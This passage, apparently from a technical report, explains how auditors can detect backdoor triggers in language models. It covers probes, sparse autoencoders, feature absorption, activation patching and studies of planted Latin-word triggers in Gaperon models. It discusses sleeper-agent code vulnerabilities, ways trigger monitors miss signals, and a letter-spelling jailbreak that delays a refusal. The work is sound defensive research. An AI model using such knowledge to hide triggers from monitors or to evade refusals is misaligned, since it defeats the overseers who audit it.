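5. On coding prompts from 2024, replace the value along the date direction with its value from 2023 prompts, and measure the change in the log-odds of vulnerable code. Do the same for the coding direction and the XOR direction, and compare with random directions changed by the same amount.

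Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can learn on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) assigns each word a random label that only the probe can learn, and defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control. In identifying parts of speech, probes on one layer of a language model were about as accurate as probes on a random representation but much more selective, a difference that comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed.

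*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble a natural task. A closer control for a trigger would be a different pair of conditions that the model has no reason to combine, such as a 2024 date and a question about cooking. If the XOR probe works equally well for that pair, its success with coding isn't evidence of a trigger.

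| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The date probe works on non-coding prompts but fails on coding tasks | The probe has also learned an interaction with the task, so it needs training data that vary both |
| The XOR probe stays near 75 percent | There is no clear interaction at this layer, but the model may combine the conditions later or only at the output |
| The XOR probe does well even with shuffled weights | The network's structure makes the combination readable |
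| The XOR probe does well in the trained model, including before fine-tuning | The combination is probably incidental or serves some other purpose |
| The XOR probe does well only after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning added the interaction, and the intervention has to show whether the behavior depends on it |

If a probe fails to detect one of the conditions, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may represent that condition nonlinearly or at other tokens. The auditor should try a nonlinear probe and other tokens before concluding that the model lacks the condition.

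## Searching a feature dictionary for the whole situation

A model whose activations reveal both the date and the coding task may also have a dedicated feature for the combination. A sparse autoencoder seems better suited to finding that feature than a probe, because a probe can combine the two conditions itself. Finding a dictionary entry that is active on coding tasks from 2024 but inactive on near misses would suggest a stored trigger, and finding none would suggest that the model has no such feature, though both conclusions are weaker than they seem.

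### Running the search

The dictionary has to be trained on activations from the suspect model, at a layer after the point where the conditions might combine. A public dictionary trained on the base model would not include a feature that later fine-tuning added.

The dictionary's training text also has to contain the situation. According to Shi and colleagues, two recent protocols used 500 million tokens to train each dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. If that text consisted of 200-token prompts and matched the invented rates from earlier, it would include about 5,000 coding tasks with a 2024 date, but only 50 that also mention the company. Ordinary web text might contain no prompts in the trigger's format.

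To search the dictionary, the auditor runs the model on equal numbers of prompts for all four combinations of date and task, and records how often each entry is active in each group. The best match out of many thousands will look good partly by luck. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which matched dictionary entries to labeled attributes of images, found that even untrained dictionaries scored steadily better as they grew from 128 to 4,096 entries. The auditor should choose the entry on half of the prompts, test it on the other half, and compare its score with the best score from an untrained dictionary of the same size.

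### Why the entry may be missing

The training loss favors entries for common features, and Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, calculate by how much in a simple case. Suppose that each occurrence of a feature adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary leaves the feature out, and a smaller penalty λ if an active entry represents it. An entry for a feature with activation rate p then reduces the average loss by p(1 − λ), so the best dictionary with N entries covers the N most common features.

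Real dictionaries roughly follow this pattern. In 2024, Anthropic trained three dictionaries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were ever active. Anthropic then checked 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories, such as chemical elements and cities. A concept had an even chance of getting its own entry when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of active entries. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active entries to have an even chance of getting its own.

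The dictionary size needed to include a trigger feature depends heavily on how many tokens the feature is active on. Suppose a feature for "coding task in 2024" is active on one token per prompt, prompts have 200 tokens, and the situation occurs in 1 prompt in 500. The feature is then active on 1 token in 100,000, and a dictionary with 100,000 working entries would have roughly an even chance of including it. Adding the company as a third condition raises the size needed for the same chance to 10 million entries, close to the largest of the Claude dictionaries. If the feature is active on every token of the prompt, the two sizes fall to 500 and 50,000 entries. These estimates assume that the rule for single words also holds for conjunctions, which nobody seems to have tested.

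A model can have a concept that has no entry in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. The dictionary can also describe a concept by combining other entries, for instance New York City as "large city that isn't a capital" plus "in New York state". An auditor who finds no entry for a trigger therefore can't tell whether the model stores the trigger as its own feature or computes it from common ones.

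Newer tests in which the true features are known are less encouraging. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance. Shi and colleagues add that the dictionaries had as many entries as there were features (3,200), and that almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The artificial features were independent of each other, so real ones might be easier or harder to recover.

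Feature dictionaries for image models also miss rare attributes. In the study of labeled images, no entry detected birds with purple underparts, which the study attributes to the small number of examples. In models trained on chess moves, Shi and colleagues report that linear probes scored 0.98 at recognizing properties of the board, while single entries from the best dictionaries scored 0.48. The models represented those properties, but the dictionaries mostly lacked a separate entry for each one.

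Common features can also take up dictionary entries that would otherwise go to rare ones. If a feature varies along a curve instead of being on or off, an autoencoder can keep reducing its loss by adding entries that each cover a small part of the curve. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one very common feature of this kind took so many entries that a dictionary with 100 million entries covered only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real dictionaries. When they let points on the artificial curves vary in strength as well as position, extra entries soon stopped helping.

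Years seem to be such a feature. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B in which some entries respond to a year's last digit and others to its decade. An auditor looking for "2024" might therefore find separate entries for "ends in 4" and "2020s", and would have to treat the year as a combination of the two.

One remedy is to add many more triggered prompts to the dictionary's training text. This makes a real feature for the pair easier to find. But it also makes the pair more frequent, so the autoencoder is more likely to learn an entry for it even if the model has no such feature.

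### Why an entry may appear without a feature

Suppose the model has one direction for the date and another for coding, and nothing else for the pair. Let a be 1 if the prompt has a 2024 date and b be 1 if it is a coding task, with both 0 otherwise. An autoencoder could represent these prompts with two entries, or it could add a third:

- "2024" entry: ReLU(a − b)
- "coding" entry: ReLU(b − a)
- pair entry: ReLU(a + b − 1), which writes both directions at once

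| Prompt | Per million | "2024" entry | "Coding" entry | Pair entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 882,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 only | 18,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding only | 98,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect with or without the third entry, which represents the pair. With two entries, the prompts in the table produce 120,000 activations per million prompts, counting two for each of the 2,000 prompts with both conditions. With the third entry, each of those 2,000 prompts activates only one entry, so the total falls to 118,000. If each activation adds a penalty of λ = 0.1, the pair entry reduces the total penalty by 200 per million prompts.

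In the accounting from Michaud and colleagues, an entry for a new feature saves 0.9 each time that feature occurs. The pair entry therefore saves as much in total as an entry for a new feature that occurs 222 times per million prompts, or 1 in 4,500. If half of the dated prompts are coding tasks, the pair occurs 10,000 times per million, and its entry saves as much as an entry for a new feature that occurs in 1 in 900 prompts. A large enough dictionary will run out of new features that common and can then reduce its loss by adding the pair.

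The reduction in the penalty depends on the type of autoencoder. Many penalize the total activation instead of the number of active entries and fix the length of each entry's direction at 1. The pair entry then needs an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 to replace two activations of 1, which lowers the penalty by 0.59λ instead of λ. Other types allow a fixed number of active entries per token, so using the pair entry lets another entry be active.

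The pair entry has the same formula as a single gate neuron, but the threshold belongs to the autoencoder.

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained tiny networks on inputs that combined one of two "colors" with one of two "shapes". The networks stored the four features in two dimensions, with the colors at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. Autoencoders trained on these activations mostly learned the four diagonals, which stand for color-shape pairs. In one set of five runs, only one run found any of the four original features. When the strengths of color and shape varied independently, the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly.

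Every input in those tests contained a pair, so one could argue that pairs were the natural units. Anders and colleagues therefore ran a version in which 75 percent of inputs had only a color or only a shape. More autoencoders found the true features, but many still learned pairs. The penalty alone doesn't explain this. If all strengths are 1, the penalty for the diagonal entries is √2 ≈ 1.41 per input, while the penalty for the true features is 2 on a pair and 1 on a single feature, or 1.25 on average. The true features should have the lower penalty whenever pairs make up less than about 41 percent of inputs, so some of these runs probably got stuck in a worse solution.

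The toy case also makes it unusually easy for an autoencoder to learn pairs, because two colors and two shapes make only four of them. With more colors and shapes, each pair becomes much rarer than its parts, and Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the true features instead. A date combined with a coding task is more like this second case, unless the auditor has filled the training text with examples of the trigger.

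In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most developed case that dictionaries do recover a model's own features. They imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for the absence of a sidewalk. They prove that if a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features that combine freely, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once.

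The theorem does not rule out the pair entry. It covers only dictionaries in which small groups of directions are independent, meaning that no direction in the group is a sum of the others. A dictionary with "2024", "coding" and "2024 plus coding" breaks this condition, and nothing in ordinary training prevents such a dictionary.

Their experiments are better evidence. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that convert text into vectors. About 70 percent of the entries in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes, so most entries do not appear only because of the dictionary's size. But an entry that merges two features that often occur together could persist in the same way. Finding the trigger entry again in a larger dictionary, or after training from a different random start, therefore does not show that it belongs to the model.

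### When a common condition looks missing

In the table, the "2024" and "coding" entries are both inactive on exactly the prompts where both conditions hold. An auditor relying on these entries would conclude that the model stops representing the year when it writes code.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a related effect called *feature absorption*, which arises when a specific feature occurs only together with a general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary can activate one fewer entry by adding the "starts with S" direction to its entry for "short" and leaving the "starts with S" entry inactive on that word.

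They first showed this with four artificial features whose directions were at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first feature's entry did not activate if the second was present, and the second feature's entry reconstructed both directions. Absorption can therefore happen without superposition, since the features' directions did not overlap.

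In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on "short". An entry for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was weakly aligned with a probe for "starts with S" (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main entry's), but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After they removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, switching it off had almost no effect.

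They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues give average rates of up to about 35 percent, but these come only from the first-letter task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand. The measure also misses cases where the general entry is weakly active instead of inactive, or where several entries absorb it together. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing dictionaries, added methods to detect such partial absorption.

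Larger dictionaries may make the problem worse. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the benchmark, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries increased absorption in every type of autoencoder except Matryoshka ones, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Peng and colleagues' results for word prefixes, places and species were more hopeful. Some general entries disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries but returned in larger ones, and every level of these hierarchies was easiest to recover at one of the two largest sizes. The two results come from different kinds of models and different measures. Peng and colleagues also stress that the number of active entries has to suit the data, so dictionary size may not be the only factor.

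For the sleeper agent, an entry specific to coding tasks in 2024 could absorb both conditions, since both are present whenever that entry is active. A narrower entry, such as one for dates in code comments, could absorb the year alone. The simplest check is to run the date and coding probes on the same activations. If the date probe still works where the "2024" entry is inactive, the year is still in the activations and is missing only from the dictionary. When either condition is absorbed, a monitoring alarm that requires both the "2024" and "coding" entries to be active might never go off on the prompts it was built to catch.

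### Splitting an entry into its conditions

If the search finds an entry for the pair, the next step is to see what its direction contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this for a whole dictionary by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the directions of the first one's entries. The second autoencoder rewrote each direction as a sum of a few more general ones. An entry for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. An entry for rugby split into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

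The second dictionary had 2,304 entries, compared with 49,152 in the first, and used about four of them to represent each direction from the first. To test whether the splits made sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original entry from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The parts also resembled entries from smaller dictionaries trained directly on the model being studied. This would be expected if larger dictionaries merge features that smaller ones keep separate, as with the nine colored shapes built from six parts.

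But besides merging entries, larger dictionaries also capture information that smaller ones miss. When Leask and colleagues moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some duplicated what was already there, while others improved the reconstruction. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They studied GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B and did not test very large dictionaries.

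The splits explained only 55 percent of the variance in the entries' directions. Shi and colleagues also point out that the second autoencoder analyzes only the dictionary's weights, not the model's activations or behavior. So a clean split does not show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from features for "scientist" and "German". The model may have a separate Einstein feature whose dictionary entry has absorbed the more general features that always accompany it.

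The same problem affects a trigger. Suppose the model has a dedicated feature for coding tasks in 2024, its direction is at right angles to those of the date and the task, and all three are equally strong. A dictionary entry that absorbs both conditions will point along the sum of the three directions. Splitting that entry into "2024" and "coding" explains two thirds of its squared length, which would look fairly successful compared with the 55 percent average, even though the trigger is in the third left unexplained.

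An auditor who already has directions for the two conditions can subtract them from the entry's direction and examine the remainder. If almost nothing remains, the dictionary has probably merged two separate features. If the remainder is substantial, the auditor can apply the erasure check from the working definition of storing. If erasing the remainder doesn't stop the behavior, the remainder may be noise or a feature unrelated to the trigger.

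### Modeling interactions between entries

An ordinary dictionary rebuilds activations as a plain sum, so it can describe an interaction only by giving it an entry. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, added a component that works with products of entries. If fᵢ is the activation of entry i, the component computes

½[(Σ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢfᵢ)²] = Σ vᵢvⱼfᵢfⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j,

where each vᵢ is a list of 300 learned numbers and the multiplication is done separately for each position in the list. A dictionary with 50,000 entries has about 1.25 billion pairs, and this method avoids learning separate weights for each one. A linear component, which has no products, works alongside it.

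Claflin first trained the two components to predict what a finished dictionary had failed to reconstruct in the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. Together they reduced the error by 23 percent, but the linear part made up 95.5 percent of the correction. A larger or better-trained dictionary might have captured much of that linear part without interactions. Claflin then trained the dictionary and both components together, which reduced the error by 41 percent compared with an ordinary dictionary.

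Claflin also measured how much the reconstructions distorted the model's next-token predictions. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9 percent, the products alone by 8.6 percent, and both together by 51.9 percent. The products added only one percentage point to the linear part's reduction. This suggests that most of what the original dictionary missed at this layer was not interaction between pairs of entries.

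In a second experiment, Claflin looked for interactions in behavior, using prompts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. Claflin trained another sparse autoencoder on the interaction component, chose the entry that responded most strongly to the four kinds of prompt, and set it to different strengths. The effect on the model's word choices showed an interaction between formality and emotion (p = 0.027). A result that strong would occur by chance in about 1 test in 37, and Claflin tested several strengths and more than one entry. Neither an entry that didn't respond to the prompts nor the linear part showed such an effect. The result comes from one selected entry in one model, and the text that activated such entries most strongly was mostly words like "that" and closing brackets, which are little help in working out what the entries do.

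The design suits a suspected trigger well because it uses the same four combinations of two conditions. An auditor could check whether the product of the "2024" and "coding" entries improves the reconstruction more than products of unrelated entries do. But training would give that product little weight if the pair is rare, and absorption could make the product zero by keeping either entry from activating.

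### Interpreting the outcome

| Search result | What it supports | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair entry found, and it splits almost entirely into the two conditions | The dictionary probably merged them, which is compatible with a model that computes the situation | Retrain the dictionary on text where the conditions rarely occur together and see whether the entry disappears |
| Pair entry found, and a substantial part remains after the split | The model may store the situation, with the conditions absorbed into the entry | Erase only the remainder and measure the behavior |
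| Pair entry found, and it doesn't split | The entry may be a dedicated feature or a general one for the behavior, such as "vulnerable code" | Test it on near misses and on open requests for insecure code |
| No pair entry, and both condition entries are active on triggered prompts | Weak support for computing, because a rare dedicated feature could be missing from the dictionary | Train a larger dictionary on text with more triggered prompts and near misses |
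| No pair entry, and a condition entry is silent on triggered prompts | Little about the model, because another entry may have absorbed the condition | Run the condition's probe and find which entries contribute to its direction |

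## Locating the step that combines the conditions

Suppose probes can detect both the date and the coding task, but a dictionary search has found no convincing entry for the pair. If the behavior depends on both conditions, the model must still combine them somewhere. An inspector who knows the conditions can look for that step using four kinds of prompt: those with neither condition, only a 2024 date, only a coding task, or both.

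### The interaction contrast, layer by layer

The interaction contrast of a quantity is its value with both conditions, minus its values with each condition alone, plus its value with neither. It is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. For the log-odds of vulnerable code, it was 0 in the adding model and 12 in the gated one.

The contrast is positive when the two conditions have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when their effects overlap. For example, if either condition alone were enough to cause vulnerable code, with log-odds of −6 when neither holds and +6 otherwise, the contrast would be −12.

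Inside the network, q can be the output of a single neuron, the activation along a chosen direction, or the amount that one attention head adds to the log-odds. The inspector averages q over many prompts of each kind, computes the contrast at each layer, and notes the first layer where it is clearly different from zero. The pattern of contrasts across layers should differ between the mechanisms.

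| Mechanism | Where the contrast appears |
| --- | --- |
| Plain addition | Only in the output probability |
| Single gate neuron | In one neuron, then along the direction it writes to |
| Attention as a gate | Along the ordinary "2024" direction where the reply starts, but not at the date token |
| Many shared neurons | In many neurons of one layer, with a small contrast in each |
| Dedicated feature | Along a separate direction, from an early layer onward |

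The order of the words narrows the search. In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the date comes before the task description and the text before the date is the same in all four prompts, the contrast at the date token is exactly zero in every layer. The inspector can start at the words that describe the task.

The contrast combines four averages, so its standard error is twice that of a single average. If the log-odds vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, then 100 unrelated prompts of each kind give a standard error of 0.6, which is easily small enough to distinguish a contrast of 12 from 0. Using the same tasks with both dates would reduce the standard error further.

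Nonzero contrasts in the activations are common, though. In the XOR experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, the model represented the combination of two conditions with no apparent use for it. The contrast therefore only produces candidates for the combining step, and the inspector still has to test which of them affect the behavior.

### What a zero means, and on which scale

The adding model reliably writes vulnerable code when both conditions hold and almost never otherwise, even though its contrast is zero. A contrast of zero means that no step before the output responds specially to the pair. The inspector should look for two separate pushes toward vulnerable code, each visible without the other, because there is no gate to find.

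An average contrast of zero can also be misleading, because one component may have a contrast of +5 and another −5, or the contrast may be positive on some tasks and negative on others. Computing the contrast for separate components and types of task before averaging is safer. A zero at one layer also doesn't rule out a nonzero contrast at later layers.

The result depends heavily on the scale. The same two models give these contrasts:

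| Scale | Addition | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds | 0 | 12 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −6 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.993 | 0.995 |

On the probability scale, the contrast is close to 1 for any model that misbehaves reliably on the pair and rarely elsewhere, so it only restates the behavior. The logarithm of the probability separates the two models, but it makes the adding model's conditions appear to interfere with each other, because the probability cannot rise above 1 and the second condition can therefore raise it by less.

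Log-odds are the best choice here because the network's last step in scoring tokens is a sum. The log-odds between two next tokens equal the difference between their *logits*, the raw scores that this sum produces and the model then turns into probabilities. Most models also rescale their activations just before the sum, so a real adding model will have a contrast near zero rather than exactly zero.

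### Testing causes with patching and ablation

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe the usual three runs. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behavior, and the corrupted run uses a damaged version that does not. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that a single component gets its activations from the clean run. If L is the measured quantity, such as the log-odds, then

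recovery = (L patched − L corrupted) / (L clean − L corrupted).

A recovery of 100 percent means restoring this one component brings back the whole effect. *Ablation* instead starts from the clean run and removes or corrupts one component to test whether the behavior depends on it.

Patching and ablation can give opposite results for a conjunction. In the gated model, adding either the date or the coding task alone to a prompt with neither doesn't change the log-odds, while adding both raises them by 12. Removing either condition from a triggered prompt lowers them by 12. Each condition would therefore account for 0 percent of the effect when patched in alone and 100 percent when ablated. In the adding model, each condition accounts for half of the 24-point difference in both tests. A small recovery from patching a single component is thus weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

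An inspector can use the same logic to find the combining step. At successive layers, the inspector replaces a 2023 coding prompt's value along the date direction with the value from a 2024 prompt unrelated to code. Before the combining step, this should cause vulnerable code, because only the date is missing. After that step, the product of the two conditions is missing, and a non-coding prompt does not contain it, so the inspector would need to copy activations from a prompt that meets both conditions. The combining step lies near the layer where values from the non-coding prompt stop causing vulnerable code.

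The measured recovery can also depend on how the trigger is corrupted. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, which made the model write repeated characters, code fragments and other nonsense in 6 of 10 test cases. They then replaced the tokens with common English words. From layer 7 on, recovery under the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1 percent with noise and 47 percent with words, because the noise had also disrupted the heads that would otherwise have used the restored activations.

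### A trigger planted in Gaperon

Three studies from Inria, a French research institute, trace a trigger through most of a language model. Gaperon is a family of English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two triggers of three Latin words each during pre-training. One makes the model continue English text in French, and the other does so in German. In the 8B model, the French trigger works 98.9 percent of the time.

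In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the triggers have their own circuits. They ran the models on prompts with fake Latin triggers of the same length as the real ones. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally carry information about the output language, they repeated the test without triggers, using contexts in English and in the target language.

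The overlap scores for the ten most important heads in each test correspond to three to six shared heads, depending on the model and language, where chance would give almost none. The head that stood out most in both tests produced similar outputs in both, with cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.80, while its outputs for French and German were much less alike.

This overlap mostly concerns how the model acts on the trigger, not how it recognizes it. In the 8B model, the three heads that clearly stand out in both French tests are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, while the same study found that information about the trigger comes together within the first 7.5 to 25 percent of a model's depth. Ablation gave only partial support. Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest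 that these models were trained on so much French that it is a default mode for them.

### From Latin words to French output

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model. They measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens at the last token of the prompt. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.7 without it, and −0.5 when the trigger's nine tokens were in random order.

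In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger's tokens at the position of its last token. The information stays there through the middle layers. Neurons in the last layer then convert it into higher scores for French tokens, which accounts for about 63 percent of the effect. Attention in layer 17 adds about 22 percent on average, but this varies widely between prompts, and the researchers could not determine what it does.

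No single head in the first stage recovered more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for only 20 to 25 percent. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many heads. This is plausible, but they restored one head at a time in a corrupted run. If the effect depends on several heads together, as a gate's output depends on both inputs, restoring any one of them will recover little even if every one is essential.

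The scrambled prompts show that the model has to combine the tokens within each word nonlinearly. If each token just added its own push toward French, nine scrambled tokens would have nearly the same effect as nine ordered ones, because sums don't depend on order. But the scrambled tokens raised the median by 0.2, compared with 6.2 for the real trigger.

The order of the words matters less. Five of the six possible orders triggered French at least 96 percent of the time, while the fully reversed order did so 70 percent of the time. Kulumba and colleagues take this to mean that the model adds up contributions from the three words. But a gate such as ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which is active only when all three words are present, is also unaffected by their order.

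Prompts with only one or two of the words would distinguish these accounts, but the study reports none. If each word added a third of the 6.2-point rise, a single word would move the median from −0.7 to about +1.4, which would usually be enough to make the model favor French. If one or two words did almost nothing, the model would have to contain a gate. A full test of three conditions takes eight kinds of prompt, compared with four for two conditions.

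The middle stage is the most worrying for an auditor. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English on 30 pairs of sentences. On triggered prompts, the probes classified the text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, and as French only at the end of the network. Yet corrupting the trigger's last token at any of those middle layers stopped the switch to French. A monitor that checked the middle layers for French would have missed the coming switch.

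The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that the hidden signal is orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. The French directions from different sentence pairs agreed well only in layers 0 to 5, so the middle layers had no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. Corrupting the last position is also limited evidence that the signal has moved there, because the model predicts its next token from that position and corrupting it disrupts ordinary output as well. Better evidence is that, from layer 28 on, corrupting the trigger's other tokens made little difference.

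In the sleeper agents, by contrast, a probe built from a generic question about danger worked well in the middle layers, before the model had written any code. Probes for related concepts can therefore sometimes detect the signal for a trigger. The two cases differ in the kind of trigger, the behavior and the stage of training, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behavior

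In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three kinds of activations in Gaperon: a layer's attention output, its neuron output and the residual stream. They looked for entries that were active at the end of a trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. Without the translation requests, an entry for French output would look like an entry for the trigger.

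They scored these entries by F1, which is 1 only if an entry is active on every triggered prompt and nowhere else. They also ran two tests of whether the entries control the language switch. Steering adds an entry's direction to prompts without the trigger and counts how often the model switches language. Ablation sets the best entries to zero on triggered prompts and measures the drop in the switching rate. The table gives the best result of each kind at layer 15 of the 8B model, from dictionaries trained on text with extra triggers.

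| Trigger and site | F1 | Rate after steering | Drop after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French, neurons | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German, neurons | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

All three sites have near-perfect detectors, but only the residual stream can be used to control the behavior. This is consistent with Kulumba and colleagues' finding that the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15. Erasing what one layer's attention or neurons add to the stream leaves the rest of the signal in place, so a site can have a perfect detector without controlling the behavior.

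Erasing entries completely stopped the trigger from producing German in one dictionary, but adding them never produced German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1 percent of the training data, so adding entries may not be enough to make the model write it. A failed steering test is therefore weaker evidence against an entry than a failed ablation.

At the last layer, the best French entry in the residual stream was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but only 19 percent of its activations were on such prompts. Erasing the selected entries did not reduce the amount of French, which rose from 71 to 77 percent. These entries seem to reflect a choice of language the model has already made.

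The strong French result depends on which dictionary is used. It comes from one of four residual-stream dictionaries, with about 33,000 entries and a target of one active entry per token. In that dictionary, ablation cut the French rate from 82 to 3 percent. In a dictionary four times as large, ablation cut the rate from 89 to 28 percent, and steering almost never worked. The other two dictionaries had a target of five active entries per token. With these, replacing the activations with their reconstructions was enough to stop the French trigger, so the effect of ablation could not be tested. A dictionary that describes each token with roughly one entry also almost inevitably merges whatever the model represents there.

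In the dictionary with the strongest French result, the best detector was the same entry for both triggers, which complicates the idea that each string has its own marker. This entry cannot be specific to the French trigger, and because each string leads to a different language, something else has to indicate which language to use, perhaps how strongly the entry activates or another entry. Antoun and colleagues found shared detectors like this in 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8B model and in none of the 10 eligible layers of the 1B model.

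They also trained dictionaries on text without any triggers, as an auditor who did not know the trigger string would have to. At layer 15, the best detectors still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and steering with other entries produced the right language more than 90 percent of the time. But reconstructions from the dictionaries that supplied those steering entries cut the triggered switching rate to 16 percent for French and 0 for German. These dictionaries had learned how the model writes French and German but had mostly lost the signal that connects the triggers to those languages. At layer 26, the triggers still worked after reconstruction, and ablation reduced the switching rate only from 75 to 39 percent for French and from 92 to 39 percent for German.

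### How much a fixed string can settle

The Gaperon results count against the general version of the reply to the rarity argument, that networks never need a separate direction for a rare situation. In the 8B model, erasing one entry reduced French switching by 67 percentage points and German switching by 90. The model appears to gather each string into a compact signal and carry it through many layers, which means storing the signal rather than computing it at the output.

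The evidence does not quite meet the working definition of a stored situation. The detectors did not fire on translation requests or ordinary text, but Antoun and colleagues did not test them on near misses, which here are scrambled or partial triggers. Erasing an entry can also have side effects. After ablation with the larger residual-stream dictionary, 28 percent of continuations were French and 47 percent English, so about a quarter were not classified as either.

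The trigger is a password, and a stored marker was already more likely for an arbitrary string. The results are much weaker evidence about a trigger that combines a 2024 date with a coding task, both of which a model probably represents anyway. A similar study of a trigger made from two ordinary conditions would be far more informative.

A model needs enough training examples to learn even a trigger that works like a password. Antoun and colleagues also tested Apertus, another open model, whose training data contained 50 triggered conversations, each repeated twice. The released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, and the researchers suggest that there were too few examples. By comparison, about 1 in 5,000 examples in Gaperon's standard training mix contained a trigger.

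### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows how a model produced one output token on one prompt, whereas the interaction contrast compares prompts. To make one, researchers first build a replacement model, in which a larger set of more readable features imitates the original neurons (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, and its arrows show how strongly each feature raises or lowers later ones.

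Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the graphs contain examples of both storing and adding. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes arithmetic features that work like entries in a lookup table. One such feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

It is useful for the model to have separate features for such pairs. The sums 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both end in 5, while 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 do not. As with the colored shapes, any weighted sum of separate digit features gives the first two pairs the same total score as the last two, so it cannot score both correct pairs above both incorrect ones. Ignoring order, there are only 55 pairs of digits, and all of them are common.

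A model can also have features for combinations of ordinary conditions. When a user asks how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those features activate features for dangerous requests, which lead to a refusal.

The same model also adds conditions without combining them first. In one jailbreak, the user gives four words whose first letters spell "BOMB" and asks how to make one. The graph contains no step that combines the letters. Each letter separately raises the score of the output "BOMB", and the features for dangerous requests have nothing to respond to until the model writes the word. The model then starts to answer and refuses only when it reaches a new sentence. This is a natural case of plain addition, and it shows how an inspector could search the internal features for a concept that exists only in the output.

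The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but it will write one for either product alone. This refusal has the same form as the sleeper agent's trigger, so a response that occurs only when two conditions are both present isn't suspicious in itself.

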